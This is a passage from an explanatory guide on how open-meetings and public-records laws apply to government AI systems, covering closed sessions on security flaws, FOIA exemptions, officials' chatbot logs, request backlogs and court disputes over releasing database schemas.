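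The Texas Attorney General's *2024 Open Meetings Handbook* (2024) says a council may consult its lawyer privately about the legal issues in awarding a contract, but not about the contract's merits or cost. Virginia's law likewise does not let a body close a meeting merely because its lawyer is there, but it does let the body discuss a contract privately when openness would weaken its bargaining position. Texas gives a similar option to county commissioners, who must vote for it unanimously, but not to city councils in general. A council that wants to keep its negotiating limit secret from an AI supplier should look for a bargaining exemption like these instead of stretching a security exemption.

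The penalties in Texas are heavier than those in the Illinois opinions. Any interested person, including a journalist, can sue to stop or reverse a violation. A judge can privately review the certified agenda or recording and order the release of any part that should have been public. An action that breaks the law is voidable, meaning that a court can cancel it, so a supplier could lose a contract because the council closed the wrong part of a meeting. A member who knowingly joins an illegal closed meeting commits a crime punishable by a fine of $100 to $500, one to six months in jail, or both. A member who reasonably relied on a written opinion from the body's lawyer has a defence. Leaking the recording of a lawfully closed session is also a crime.

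### Discussing AI security in public

Many discussions of AI security do not need a closed session. On July 15, 2026, a subcommittee of the Maryland Cybersecurity Council held an online public meeting whose topics included how people use AI to find, exploit and repair vulnerabilities. The council's *Draft Meeting Minutes* (2026) record that the chair described a series of roundtables with speakers from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google's security firm Mandiant and the Cloud Security Alliance. A staff member then presented a survey of 64 respondents from Maryland's public sector. The survey covered whether they had an inventory of their equipment, how confident they were of stopping certain threats, what gaps they had and how much money they would need to close them.

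If one town had given those answers about itself in public, it might have told an attacker where to try first. Pooled results from 64 respondents show legislators the size of the problem without pointing to anyone's network, at least if nobody breaks them down too finely. The subcommittee also heard a Johns Hopkins University researcher present a framework for public bodies that buy AI models, covering areas such as use, cost, safety and evaluation. Members commented on it in public, which was safe because the framework describes questions to ask a supplier, not the answers for any one product.

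The subcommittee had an easier task than a city council, because it did not have to decide what to do about a specific flaw in a specific system. But councils can use the same method. A councillor can ask in public how many serious flaws a test found, how long repairs usually take and who checks them. She needs a closed session only when a useful answer would reveal where a flaw is or how to exploit it.

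### The example city splits its agenda

The example city's council must now decide whether to renew its fraud-scoring tool. A test report contains several findings about error rates. It also describes one vulnerability that the supplier has not fixed, which could let an outsider change stored scores through the web page where claimants upload documents. The drafts below assume that the city is in Texas and borrow some safeguards from other states.

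The work starts before the meeting. Staff divide the report into a public part, with the error rates, and a security annex that describes the vulnerability as "finding S-1". They ask the supplier whether it can repair the flaw or switch off the page before the council meets. If it could, the council might not need to close anything. Here the page has to stay on because claimants depend on it, and the councillors want to ask the city's security officer how likely an attack is. The clerk posts this agenda:

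> **7A. Fraud-scoring tool: test results.** Error rates, including differences between groups of claimants. Public comment and discussion.
>
> **7B. Fraud-scoring tool: security assessment.** Closed session under Texas Government Code, section 551.089(1).
>
> **7C. Fraud-scoring tool: contract.** Possible vote to renew, change or end the contract. Public comment and discussion.

The error rates come first so that residents hear them before they comment on the contract. Texas gives people a right to speak before or during the council's consideration of an open item, and they can use that right better if they know the figures. Item 7B does not mention an unfixed flaw, because attackers can read the agenda three days before the council can act on the flaw. Item 7C lists the possible decisions so that it is more specific than Okawville's "Personnel issues". The council could try to move the whole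 report into closed session by calling it a security audit, but a judge would probably see that error rates have nothing to do with security.

After item 7A, a councillor makes the motion to close:

> "I move that we go into closed session under section 551.089(1) to discuss item 7B, the security assessment of the fraud-scoring tool. We will discuss only finding S-1, the risk it creates and how to repair it. The city attorney and the city's security officer will stay. The clerk will record the session. We will return to open session before we discuss the contract."

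In Texas the mayor would only have to announce the session and identify the section of the law that permits it. The vote, borrowed from Alaska, records each councillor's position, and the limit on the subject makes it easier for any member to object if someone strays. The supplier's representative waits outside to avoid the problem the Alaskan loan fund ran into. The council records the whole session, as a Florida body would have to, because the recording will be its best evidence if a resident complains.

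In the closed session, councillors can ask how hard the flaw is to use, whether anyone has used it and how long the repair will take. Whether the tool is worth its price is a separate question that belongs under item 7C. The case is harder when a councillor thinks the flaw is serious enough to end the contract, because under the Illinois test her view is arguably intertwined with the security finding. She can avoid the problem by saying in public that she will vote no for security reasons, without giving details.

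The public minute reads:

> "At 7:40 p.m. the mayor announced a closed session under section 551.089(1) on the security assessment of the fraud-scoring tool. The council voted 8 to 1 to close, with Councillor Reyes opposed. The city attorney and the security officer attended. The clerk recorded the session. The council returned to open session at 8:05 p.m. It took no vote in the closed session."

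The times show that the private discussion lasted 25 minutes, which is plausible for one finding. Readers would question a two-hour discussion. The names show who heard the details, so investigators would know where to begin if the details leaked.

The mayor then reports aloud, which Texas does not require:

> "We discussed one security finding and the plan to repair it. We did not discuss the error rates or whether to renew the contract. The technology director will tell the council at a public meeting when the repair is complete."

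Under item 7C the council debates the contract and votes to renew it for one year, on condition that the supplier repairs finding S-1 within 30 days and that the city tests the error rates again before the next renewal. The council must vote on these conditions in public, because deciding them in private would break Texas law. An attacker could learn from them that the tool has an unfixed flaw, though not where the flaw is. The council accepts that risk so that residents know it has renewed the contract for a tool with a known weakness. If the security officer thought even this revealed too much, the council could delay the vote until the supplier finished the repair.

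## Answering a records request about an AI system

Discussing papers in a lawful closed session does not make them secret. If someone requests them, the public body has to decide on each one under the public-records law, which has its own exemptions. In the example city, the woman who lost part of her benefits now requests the records of the fraud-scoring tool. What she gets will depend partly on how she words the request and on what officials wrote down.

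### Asking for documents by name

A request about an algorithm may produce little. For *Algorithmic Transparency for the Smart City* (2018), law professors Robert Brauneis and Ellen Goodman filed 42 requests in 23 states about six predictive tools, including ones for policing and child protection. Only Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, gave them both its algorithm and substantial detail about how its designers had developed it. Some governments cited suppliers' trade secrets, but many had few records about how their tools worked. The study predates chatbots in government offices, but missing records are still common. Federal agencies closed almost 30 percent of the requests they processed in fiscal 2025 because they found no records, according to the Department of Justice's *2025 Annual FOIA Report Summary* (2026). That figure covers requests on all subjects.

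A clerk who receives a request for "the algorithm" may take it to mean the source code, which is the document the city has the best grounds to refuse. The woman does better to name the kinds of document that a city buying software would normally have:

> "For the fraud-scoring tool used by the benefits office, please send the contract, any impact assessment, tables of error rates (including results by group), the list of input features, any document that sets the score or rank at which staff refer a case, security test reports and the incident log. If you withhold part of a document, please send the rest and name the exemption. Please send tables as spreadsheets."

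She can also ask for "records sufficient to show" a fact, such as how many people the tool flagged last year. The clerk can then send one table instead of searching thousands of emails.

The clerk then has to search wherever the records are likely to be, which for an AI tool means at least the purchasing office, the benefits office, the technology department and the supplier. The supplier's files are the hardest to reach. Under a 1989 Supreme Court test, FOIA covers documents that an agency created or obtained and that it controls when the request arrives. FOIA also covers records that a contractor stores on the agency's behalf. It does not usually cover test results that the supplier produced for itself and never handed over, even if the agency relied on the supplier's summary of them. State laws differ on this point. An official can avoid the problem by negotiating a contract that requires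 the supplier to deliver the feature list, the test results and the incident reports.

### The federal exemptions that matter for AI

Agencies rely mostly on five of FOIA's nine exemptions when they withhold records about AI systems. State laws have their own lists of exemptions, often with similar grounds in different words.

*Exemption 1* covers information that officials have properly classified to protect national defence or foreign policy. For example, it would normally apply to the performance figures of a military targeting model. An agency has to show that it followed the classification rules, so marking a record "sensitive" is not enough.

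*Exemption 3* covers information that another statute requires or allows an agency to keep secret. A statute passed after 2009 qualifies only if it cites Exemption 3. One tax law provision closely fits scoring models. It protects the standards the Internal Revenue Service uses to select tax returns for audit, and the data behind those standards, if disclosure would seriously impair tax enforcement. No general statute protects every agency's fraud models in this way.

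*Exemption 4* covers trade secrets and confidential commercial information that an agency obtained from someone outside the government. The Supreme Court made it easier to use in 2019, when it held that a company need not prove that disclosure would cause substantial competitive harm. The exemption now depends largely on whether the company normally keeps the information private, and perhaps also on whether the government promised to keep it private. This helps suppliers of AI tools considerably. But the exemption doesn't cover information the agency produced itself, so an agency that tests a supplier's model on its own cases usually can't withhold the resulting error rates as the supplier's secret.

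*Exemption 5* covers internal documents that the government could withhold from an opponent in a lawsuit. Agencies often use it to withhold deliberations, meaning the advice and opinions that staff exchange before a decision. They must normally release facts in the same documents unless those facts would reveal the deliberations. If an agency adopts a staff member's reasoning as its official position, the exemption no longer protects that reasoning.

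*Exemption 7(E)* has one clause for law-enforcement "techniques and procedures" and another for "guidelines", and it covers both civil and criminal enforcement. According to the Department of Justice's guide to the exemption, an agency can withhold guidelines only if disclosure could reasonably be expected to risk helping people get around the law. Courts disagree about whether techniques must meet that test too. In 2022 a federal appeals court in New York read "techniques" to include the triggers that prompt officers to act, a reading that could easily cover the score at which a model flags someone. However, the exemption does not ordinarily protect techniques that the public already knows well, and courts have refused to protect wiretaps and pretext phone calls for this reason. An agency would therefore probably struggle to hide the fact that it compares claimants' bank balances with their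 applications.

### How *Milner* moved the argument

Until 2011, agencies could also withhold internal security material under Exemption 2, which covers records "related solely to the internal personnel rules and practices of an agency". In 1981 the D.C. Circuit read this to include internal documents that could help people break the law, and agencies came to use it for security plans and staff instructions.

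Glen Milner, who lived near a Navy weapons depot in Washington State, asked for data and maps showing how far an explosion there might reach. The Navy refused under Exemption 2. In *Milner v. Department of the Navy* (2011), the Supreme Court held by eight votes to one that "personnel" in that exemption refers to employment matters such as hiring, pay and discipline, which does not cover explosives maps. The Court recognised that releasing the maps might be dangerous, but said the government could classify such material, rely on another exemption or ask Congress for a new law. Later that year Congress passed a law covering certain defence infrastructure information, which agencies can now withhold under Exemption 3.

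By the Department of Justice's count, Exemption 2 made up 0.11 percent of the exemptions that agencies cited in fiscal 2025, while Exemption 7(E) made up 23.45 percent. *Milner* doesn't explain all of that difference, but an agency that wants to protect a security document now has a strong incentive to connect it with law enforcement. That is fairly easy for a fraud-scoring tool but harder for a chatbot that tells people when a national park opens. A security test of that chatbot isn't classified and may not belong to the supplier, so the agency would have to argue that preventing a break-in is itself a law-enforcement purpose. Some courts have read the phrase that broadly. Many states, including Florida, avoid this problem with an exemption written for cybersecurity records.

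### Refusing to confirm or deny

Sometimes an agency refuses to say whether it has a record. This is called a Glomar response, after the *Glomar Explorer*, a ship that the CIA used to raise part of a sunken Soviet submarine. In 1975 a journalist asked for records of the CIA's efforts to keep the story out of the press, and the agency replied that it could neither confirm nor deny that such records existed. Courts allow this answer only when an exemption protects the fact of whether the record exists.

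Two cases in the Department of Justice's guide suggest when an agency can refuse to confirm or deny that it uses AI. In 2023 the D.C. Circuit accepted the FBI's refusal to say whether it had exchanged certain communications with banks, because an answer would have revealed a technique. But in 2019 a federal court in California rejected the same response to a request about social media surveillance, because the public already knew that agencies watched social media and confirming it would not reveal how the FBI did so. An agency could therefore have a good reason for refusing to say whether it uses one company's model to trace anonymous accounts, but a weak one for refusing to say whether it uses AI at all. The example city could not refuse to confirm that it uses its fraud-scoring tool, because its council renewed the contract in public.

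FOIA also lets agencies treat three narrow categories of law-enforcement and national-security records as not subject to the act. Agencies used these exclusions only 75 times in fiscal 2025.

### Officials' prompts and chatbot answers

Officials who use a chatbot for work create a new kind of document, a log of their questions and the chatbot's answers. The log sometimes also shows how much of an answer ended up in a public document. Reporters have requested these logs in many places, with very uneven results.

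OPB's *Washington city officials are using ChatGPT for government work* (2025) reports that two public broadcasters in Washington State obtained thousands of pages of city officials' ChatGPT logs. In one case, an assistant to the mayor of Bellingham had asked ChatGPT to write a letter supporting a grant for the Lummi Nation. About half the sentences in the final letter fully or partly matched ChatGPT's text.

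A larger survey followed in the fall of 2026, when the reporter Steven Hsieh sent more than 150 requests to over 120 local governments for chatbot sessions that officials had used in making laws (*Rewrite this as a new ordinance*, Transformer, 2026). Some refused on grounds of legal privilege, a handful sent screenshots, and many were still searching when he published. The city manager of Kingsland, Georgia, sent all 1,974 sessions from his free ChatGPT account. They showed that the chatbot had written and edited most of a data-center ordinance, which the council passed 3–0. The ordinance was already public, but only the logs could show who or what had drafted it. Because the sessions were in a ChatGPT account, a search limited to the city's own servers could have missed them.

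Officials who refuse requests usually rely on exemptions for drafts and deliberation. In *25-ORD-365* (2025), the Kentucky Attorney General let Louisville withhold the AI chat histories of its mayor's office as notes and preliminary drafts. According to Brummett's *"Preliminary" by Policy* (2026), the attorney general compared prompts to an employee's first notes, and treated the answers as drafts because the city's policy required a person to review and edit them before use. The attorney general limited the decision to that policy. Brummett nevertheless advises agencies that want to release only finished work to write similar rules. This would let agencies influence what the public sees through the wording of their policies.

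Pennsylvania's Office of Open Records reached a similar result in February 2026. The public broadcaster WITF had asked more than two dozen state agencies for ChatGPT logs, and the office largely agreed with the governor that the logs were working papers and internal deliberations. WPSU's *Public access to Pennsylvania officials’ AI conversations may be limited* (2026) reports that WITF received one log from a pilot program, in which an employee asked about housing policy. Some of the chatbot's ideas resembled the governor's later housing plan. The resemblance is weak evidence of influence, because housing advocates commonly make the same proposals and the administration said the chatbot's summary had not meaningfully influenced the plan.

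The argument for secrecy has some merit, because people think more freely when nobody will publish their half-formed ideas, and a prompt can be as half-formed as a note. But a policy that requires human review is weak evidence that anyone reviewed a particular answer. In Washington, reporters found that many AI-written documents lacked the label that state guidelines required. Comparing the log with the finished document is a better test. If an official changed little, the chatbot's text is hard to describe as just a draft, and the public has more reason to see where it came from.

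Federal law also governs which AI materials an agency must preserve. The National Archives' *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) covers prompts, answers, audit trails and software. According to Government Executive's *National Archives says agencies’ AI use does not automatically create federal records* (2026), using AI does not by itself create a federal record under this guidance, but prompts and answers may qualify if they influence an agency's wider work. FedScoop reports that agencies don't have to apply the retention rules to AI use for "personal convenience". These rules don't determine what FOIA lets an agency withhold, but their practical effect may still be large, because an official can lawfully delete a chat that isn't a federal record before anyone requests it.

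As of September 2026, no court had published a decision on whether public-records laws cover officials' chatbot conversations, according to media lawyer Steve Zansberg in the Colorado Freedom of Information Coalition's *Are the government’s conversations with AI accessible under public records laws* (2026). He notes that the federal housing department had already used Exemption 5 to withhold the prompts and answers behind some of its policies.

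A case about the Pentagon may produce one of the first rulings. On July 31, 2026, The War Horse, a nonprofit newsroom that covers the military, asked the Defense Department for records of how its senior officials use generative AI. It sued on September 15, having received none. *DDF Sues Department of Defense Over Failure to Disclose Senior Leadership’s Records* (2026), a statement by the newsroom's lawyers at the Democracy Defenders Fund, says the request covers Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, his deputy, other senior officials and key advisers. The lawyers want to know whether officials have typed classified information into commercial chatbots. The statement offers no evidence that anyone did. It says the department missed a deadline but doesn't describe any claim that an exemption applies.

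If the department claims exemptions, it could reasonably use Exemption 1 for prompts that contain classified details and Exemption 5 for some policy discussions. The dates of the sessions, the names of the tools and the number of prompts would be harder to withhold. Those facts could show whether officials used approved systems but would not reveal what they asked. The department could argue that naming a tool would help a foreign intelligence service, but it has publicly promoted some of the tools.

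### Ten documents from one search

The example city's search finds ten documents. FOIA requires an agency to release any part of a record that no exemption covers, if that part can reasonably be separated from the rest. In fiscal 2025, federal agencies released records in part for about 75 percent of the requests they decided on the merits, released them in full for 19 percent and refused 6 percent completely. The table uses the federal exemptions in place of the state's. A real clerk would cite the state law, and in Texas would generally have to ask the attorney general for a ruling before withholding anything.

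| Document | Decision | Ground for withholding |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | Release; black out itemised rates if the supplier shows that it keeps them private | Exemption 4 |
| Impact assessment | Release the final version in full | None |
| Error-rate tables | Release; merge groups so small that readers could recognise someone | Personal privacy |
| Feature list | Release all but two inputs, which describe patterns of bank deposits | Exemption 7(E) |
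| Thresholds | Release | None worth claiming |
| Source code | Refuse the supplier's code; release the city's own testing scripts | Exemption 4 |
| Penetration test (a trial break-in by security experts) | Release the date, scope, and number and severity of findings; black out the details of finding S-1 | Exemption 7(E) |
| Incident log | Release dates, effects and repairs; black out names and any hole that is still open | Personal privacy; Exemption 7(E) |
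| Technology director's memo on renewing the contract | Release the facts and figures; withhold the advice | Exemption 5 |
| Chatbot session the director used to draft the memo | Treat it like the memo | Exemption 5, though the law is unsettled |

The city could probably defend withholding the thresholds as well, by calling them triggers for an investigation. But since 2016, FOIA has generally allowed agencies to withhold information only when they reasonably foresee that disclosure would harm an interest the exemption protects. Staff refer the top tenth of claimants, and a claimant who can't see her own score or anyone else's can't do much with that fact.

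The decision to release the feature list is harder. Claimants can't easily change most of the features, but a fraudster could avoid triggering the two about bank deposits by spreading the money over several accounts. If the city already tells claimants on its application form that it checks for those deposit patterns, though, they are public and the city should release those two features as well.

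The city should ask who wrote each part of the source code. The supplier sells its model to other customers and has kept the code private, so the refusal is sound for that part. But the city's own staff wrote the scripts that test for bias, and the woman may learn more from those about whether the tool treats people like her fairly.

Finding S-1 should stay secret only until the supplier repairs it. The council has already acknowledged the finding in its public minutes, so the city loses nothing by confirming that the report contains one. The clerk should schedule a second review of the redaction, because the woman won't know when the repair is finished unless someone tells her.

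The clerk also has to remove the withheld text from the files, not just cover it. Otherwise readers can still find it, as with the welfare records left in the source code of Rotterdam's charts. The clerk should label each deletion with its exemption so that the woman can challenge one without disputing all of them.

### Appeals, lawsuits and the Vaughn index

A federal requester can appeal a refusal within the agency and has at least 90 days to do so. An appeal works best when it is specific. The woman might accept the redaction of S-1 but argue that the bank-deposit inputs are common knowledge, or that the search missed the supplier's test results. If a federal appeal fails, the requester can sue in federal court. The requester can also sue without appealing if the agency misses its deadline, normally 20 working days. The judge decides the case afresh, and the agency has to justify each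 refusal. The example city's state would have its own procedure.

The requester has an obvious disadvantage in court because she hasn't seen the documents she is arguing about. In *Vaughn v. Rosen* (1973), the D.C. Circuit responded by requiring the government to itemise what it had withheld and connect each item to an exemption. Lawyers call the resulting list a Vaughn index. An entry that reads "Security information, Exemption 7(E)" would be nearly useless to the woman. But an entry that named the web page with the flaw would tell an intruder where to start. The city could write:

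> "The city is withholding the second and third paragraphs on page 14 of the penetration test under Exemption 7(E). They give the location of one unrepaired flaw and the steps for exploiting it, and the city will withhold them until the repair is complete. It has released the rest of the page, including the severity rating."

This entry lets the woman ask whether the repair is unfinished and whether both paragraphs describe the flaw. If the judge still has doubts, he can read the page privately.

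### A record backlog and new limits on requests

These rights take a long time to use. Federal agencies received a record 1,707,197 requests in fiscal 2025, nearly 14 percent more than the year before, according to the Department of Justice. The backlog of overdue requests rose 27 percent to a record 339,671, and the backlog of appeals more than doubled, while full-time-equivalent FOIA staff fell by about 14 percent. Agencies took an average of 49 days to answer even simple requests. The Department of Homeland Security received 60 percent of all requests, so the averages may be a poor guide to how long a request about an AI system would take at another agency. At the Department of Education, a simple request took 171 days on average, as the lawyer Adam Marshall notes in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Pacing FOIA's Frontier*.

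AI accounts for some of the growth in records requests. One researcher concluded that at least 29 percent of the requests the Department of Education received in July 2026 were written at least partly by AI, up from almost none before 2025. Companies also use records to find sales leads among government customers, and two of them, SmartProcure and Pursuit, each send about 180,000 requests a year. These figures come from an MIT Technology Review investigation, which Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Reports AI Is Flooding Public Records Offices With Requests* (2026) summarises. In Panton, Vermont, a town of 660 people, one clerk answers such requests and also handles the budget and tax disputes.

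Indiana responded with a law that took effect in July 2026. The Indiana Office of the Public Access Counselor's *Overview of Changes to the Access to Public Records Act (APRA)* (2026) explains that agencies may check that a requester is human, give priority to residents and charge extra for out-of-state or automated requests, up to $25 per hour of staff time. Agencies may not refuse a request merely because they suspect a machine sent it, though they may refuse one they suspect involves "data scraping", which the law defines as using an automated system to extract data from websites and other online sources. The office lists requests for large tables and structured file formats among the warning signs. Someone checking a scoring tool for bias needs that kind of file, so an agency that applied the list carelessly could refuse a serious auditor's request.

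Under California's law, which the governor signed on September 30, 2026, AI systems are not "persons" with rights under the state's records and meetings laws. The text, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), lets people use AI to help with their own requests if the volume is "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation by a natural person". This clearly protects a resident who asks a chatbot to draft one letter, but it is less certain to protect a reporter who uses AI to send 150 similar requests, as a survey of local governments may require.

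A proposal by two Pennsylvania state senators would go further by letting officials deny any request they reasonably suspect AI wrote, WPSU (2026) reports. Liz Wagenseller, who heads the state's Office of Open Records, has seen appeals that cite court cases AI invented, but she opposes a complete ban because AI has helped many ordinary people through a complicated process. The proposal would also require officials to guess whether AI wrote a request, even though authorship has no bearing on whether the public may see the record.

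Agencies are turning to AI to keep up with records requests. Marshall considers it low-risk for tasks such as acknowledging requests and removing duplicates, but argues that agencies should assess the risks before using it for more. People may then want records about these AI tools too. The Brechner Freedom of Information Project's *Study* (2025) describes a proposal to stop agencies from using the trade-secret exemption to hide how contractors' AI handles requests.

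Publishing more records in advance would reduce the work, and officials would not have to ask who sent a request or why. The law professor Margaret Kwoka recommends posting information that people commonly ask for. The example city could post the released parts of its ten documents online as soon as it has answered the woman, then send a link to the next person who asks.

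## Testing a claim that disclosure would help an attacker

When the example city answered the woman's request, it withheld two inputs about bank deposits and the details of finding S-1, the unrepaired flaw in its upload page. In both cases, it said someone could use the information to do harm. If she challenges the city, the outcome will depend on how much harm the law requires it to prove and whether anyone with technical knowledge contradicts its security staff.

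### Four standards of proof

The public body has the burden of proof under all four standards in the table, so the requester does not have to prove that disclosure is safe. The standards are listed roughly from easiest to hardest for the public body to meet.

| Standard | Example | What the public body must show |
|---|---|---|
| Categorical exemption | Illinois, for software and file layouts | The record belongs to the listed class |
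| "Could reasonably be expected to" | FOIA Exemption 7(E), for law-enforcement guidelines | Release might help someone get around the law |
| "Would jeopardize" | Illinois, for technical information that its statute doesn't list | Release would endanger the system or its data |
| Foreseeable harm | FOIA since 2016, on top of most exemptions | Release of this particular information would harm an interest that the exemption protects |

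Courts call the test in Exemption 7(E) a "relatively low bar". An agency only has to explain logically how release might create a risk, and need not show that an attack is likely. But if the facts are genuinely in dispute, the agency must prove that its version is more likely true than not, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2020) in a case about immigration databases.

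Illinois courts treat "could" and "would" as different tests. In *Chapman v. Chicago Department of Finance* (2022), the Appellate Court of Illinois contrasted a computer-security exemption that uses "would" with an exemption for security measures that uses "could". Under the "could" wording, Chicago's transit authority did not have to prove that releasing a surveillance video would make its cameras less effective. Illinois also requires a public body to prove any exemption by clear and convincing evidence, which is more than the federal court required.

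Congress added the foreseeable-harm rule to FOIA in 2016. It applies to every exemption except Exemption 3, as the D.C. Circuit explained in *Jason Leopold v. DOJ*. The same court enforced the rule in *Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press v. FBI* (2021), a case about documents on the FBI's impersonation of an Associated Press editor. The FBI lost because it had not justified withholding them, which required explaining how disclosure "would" do harm rather than how it "could".

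The rule may add little when an exemption already protects a whole category of information. The D.C. Circuit's *Gary Brown, III v. FBI* (2025) concerned witness statements about the 2015 terrorist attack in San Bernardino, California. The court accepted the FBI's explanation of how release could expose witnesses to retaliation. But it doubted that the FBI had needed to show any harm, because Congress had already decided to protect everything that confidential sources say in criminal investigations. The rule also doesn't bind states or cover requests filed before it became law, as the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press (2019) noted in a court brief.

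### A parking-ticket database in Chicago

Matt Chapman uses public records to study how Chicago issues parking tickets. His work with the newsroom ProPublica found heavier enforcement in majority-Black neighbourhoods, according to *I Went To SQL Injection Court*, an essay by Thomas Ptacek, a security researcher who testified for him. In August 2018 Chapman asked the city for the schema of CANVAS, its database of parking, red-light and speed-camera tickets. A schema lists the names of a database's tables and columns, like the tab names and header rows of a spreadsheet without the entries. People need it because it is hard to request data from a column without knowing that the column exists.

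The city refused. An Illinois exemption for technical information about computer systems lists ten kinds of material, including software, file layouts, user guides and employee manuals. The list ends with a catch-all for anything else whose release "would jeopardize" the system or its data.

At the trial in January 2020, the city's chief information security officer, Bruce Coffing, testified that an attacker without the schema has to guess, for example, whether the column for surnames is called "L_name" or "last_name". He said wrong guesses cause errors that alert the city's defenders, while an attacker who knows the names can blend in with normal activity. Coffing was especially worried about SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a box meant for something like a ticket number. If the website passes the command on to the database, the attacker could copy drivers' personal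 details or change a $500 fine to $1.

Ptacek, who has broken into systems for a living for 25 years, replied that Coffing had the order wrong. An injection attack depends on a flaw in the website's code, which the schema doesn't reveal. Once the attack works, the schema is one of the first things the attacker gets, so it is "the product of an attack". He said source code would help an attacker work quietly but the schema would not. He also said that federal agencies publish schemas on data.gov.

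His evidence had weaknesses. He had never worked with CANVAS, and he agreed that a schema could help an attacker pick out which systems hold Social Security numbers. He had also written in his affidavit that a schema would be of "marginal value" to an attacker, which the city treated as an admission that it had some value. In his essay, he calls the phrase a mistake and gives a better answer to Coffing, which is that automated programs constantly attack every system on the internet, so a few wrong guesses would hardly stand out. That answer seems strong for a public website, but perhaps weaker for an intruder already past the outer defences, where there should be fewer automated attacks.

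The trial judge found Ptacek more persuasive and ordered the city to release the schema. Coffing had claimed that knowing a column's name makes an attack quieter, but had not explained convincingly how. The Appellate Court of Illinois upheld the order in 2022. It read "would jeopardize" as applying to everything on the list, partly because the city's reading would let public bodies hide every user guide and employee manual.

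The city won its second appeal, in the Illinois Supreme Court. In *Chapman v. Chicago Department of Finance* (2023), the court held unanimously that "would jeopardize" applies only to the catch-all at the end of the list. It reasoned that the legislature had presumed that releasing the ten listed items would do harm, so a public body need not prove it. The court then compared dictionary definitions of "schema" and "file layout" and found "a difference in name only". Ptacek objects that the two terms are nearly opposites, because a schema describes data independently of how the computer arranges it in files.

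The court never decided whether releasing the schema would be dangerous, and the only judge who heard the witnesses had found that the city failed to prove that it would be. *Chapman* is therefore good authority on how to read the Illinois statute, but it does little to show that publishing column names helps attackers.

The ruling could apply to many records about AI systems. A list of the inputs to a scoring model is often a list of columns, so an Illinois city could try to withhold it as a file layout, even if no one could misuse it. The city might also call its caseworkers' instructions an employee manual. It would have more trouble withholding error rates, because they describe the system's results and not its design.

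The Better Government Association, an Illinois watchdog group, said the ruling would block access to public records and promised to seek a change in the law. A bill introduced in 2025 would require public bodies to describe each field of their databases in plain text. The state senate sent the bill back to its Assignments committee that April, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB0226* (2025).

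### The immigration databases

Susan Long and David Burnham ran the Transactional Records Access Clearinghouse at Syracuse University, which publishes data on how the federal government enforces the law. In October 2010 they asked Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) for the documentation of two databases. One is ICE's main record of arrests, detentions and deportations, and the other is a smaller copy of selected data that ICE uses for reports. They wanted the names of tables and fields, the meanings of codes, and the diagrams that show how the tables connect. ICE released 97 redacted pages and withheld the rest under Exemption 7(E), arguing that the material would help hackers. Long and Burnham sued in 2014.

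Judge Amit Mehta twice declined to rule for ICE without more evidence. He accepted that a cyberattack could count as getting around the law, but wasn't convinced that releasing the records would make one more likely to succeed. He therefore heard witnesses on May 8 and 9, 2018, which is rare in a FOIA case. Part of the hearing was closed even to the requesters.

ICE's witness, Tadgh Smith, testified that a hacker who knew the database's structure could build a copy, practise on it, and then attack precisely and hide the evidence. The requesters' expert, Paul Clark, said knowing the structure would save an attacker only "a couple queries". But Clark had assumed the databases were not especially valuable targets, and he admitted he didn't know about some of the sensitive information in them. He also did not answer Smith's point about hiding evidence.

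In June 2020 Mehta ruled that ICE could withhold the diagrams. He compared them to a museum map that would not help thieves get through the door but would let them move faster and avoid the motion sensors once inside. Saving an attacker even a little time was enough to meet Exemption 7(E)'s low standard. He might well have decided differently under the "would jeopardize" test that the Illinois appeals court had used. The technical dispute was much the same in both cases, so the legal standard probably mattered more than the computer science. In 2022 another judge went further and accepted that the schema of ICE's main database would help hackers get into it more easily, according to the Department of Justice's summary of the decision, *BuzzFeed Inc. v. DHS* (2022).

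But Mehta did not let ICE withhold everything. Smith had said that releasing any detail creates a threat, because ICE protects its systems in many layers and secrecy is part of each one. Mehta held that this policy of "virtually limitless non-disclosure" was incompatible with FOIA. Smith had also conceded that many codes and field names were harmless, and ICE had recently released some of them. Mehta ordered ICE to separate the harmless material from the rest.

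### A 66-year review

ICE responded that the review would take more than 66 years. The judge called this plan "unsatisfying" (Dreid, 2020, *DC Judge Calls ICE's 66-Year FOIA Doc Plan 'Unsatisfying'*). ICE then asked him to excuse it from the review altogether.

The requesters' lawyers proposed a shorter route in *Plaintiffs' Initial Brief in Response to This Court's Order* (Nelson and Kirkpatrick, 2020). ICE could first black out all the real table and field names in the tables that describe the databases, and release the plain-language descriptions. It could then release the tables that translate codes, which needed little or no redaction. It would not have to check the real names one at a time until after those releases.

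In *Plaintiffs' Response Brief Pursuant to This Court's Order Dated August 14, 2020*, Nelson and Kirkpatrick (2020) also challenged ICE's estimate that review would take 15 to 30 minutes a page. A trial review of a 20-page document had taken an hour, and ICE made the figures match by counting that hour six times, once for each person given the document. One person working at that speed would need three minutes a page, which would cut the total from 66 years to between 7 and 13. That is still far too long, so the proposal to start with the most useful tables mattered more than the faster pace. They added that the six reviewers had removed all but seven table names, leaving words such as "arrests", "courts" and "persons".

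Public Citizen, which represented the requesters, reports in its chronology *Long v. Immigration and Customs Enforcement* that in 2021 Mehta ordered ICE to produce the descriptive tables and the code tables with limited redactions. ICE took about a year to produce them and blacked out more than the order allowed. Nelson and Kirkpatrick (2023) pointed out in *Plaintiffs' Response Brief Regarding Disputed Claims of Exemption in EID and IIDS* that ICE had redacted descriptions of fields that record former field office directors.

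Mehta ruled on these redactions on December 2, 2025, more than 15 years after the first request. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025) divides the material roughly like this:

| ICE may withhold | ICE must release |
|---|---|
| The real names, definitions and data types of fields that link one table to another | Plain-English versions of those names, such as "Attorney ID" |
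| How its databases connect to other law-enforcement databases still in use | References to databases no longer in use |
| Details of continuing joint operations | Mentions of the Immigration and Naturalization Service, an agency that no longer exists |
| Other information about current, sensitive operations | The dates when former field office directors served |

ICE may therefore withhold the definition of a linking field but not its plain-English name, although the two mean nearly the same thing. The outcomes differed because ICE explained how the definitions would reveal the structure of the database but made only a general assertion about the plain-English names. That assertion conflicted with Smith's testimony and with a spreadsheet ICE had released in 2023. Mehta noted that ICE could have shown him sensitive evidence privately but chose not to. He found that ICE had failed to meet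 its burden "for a fourth time".

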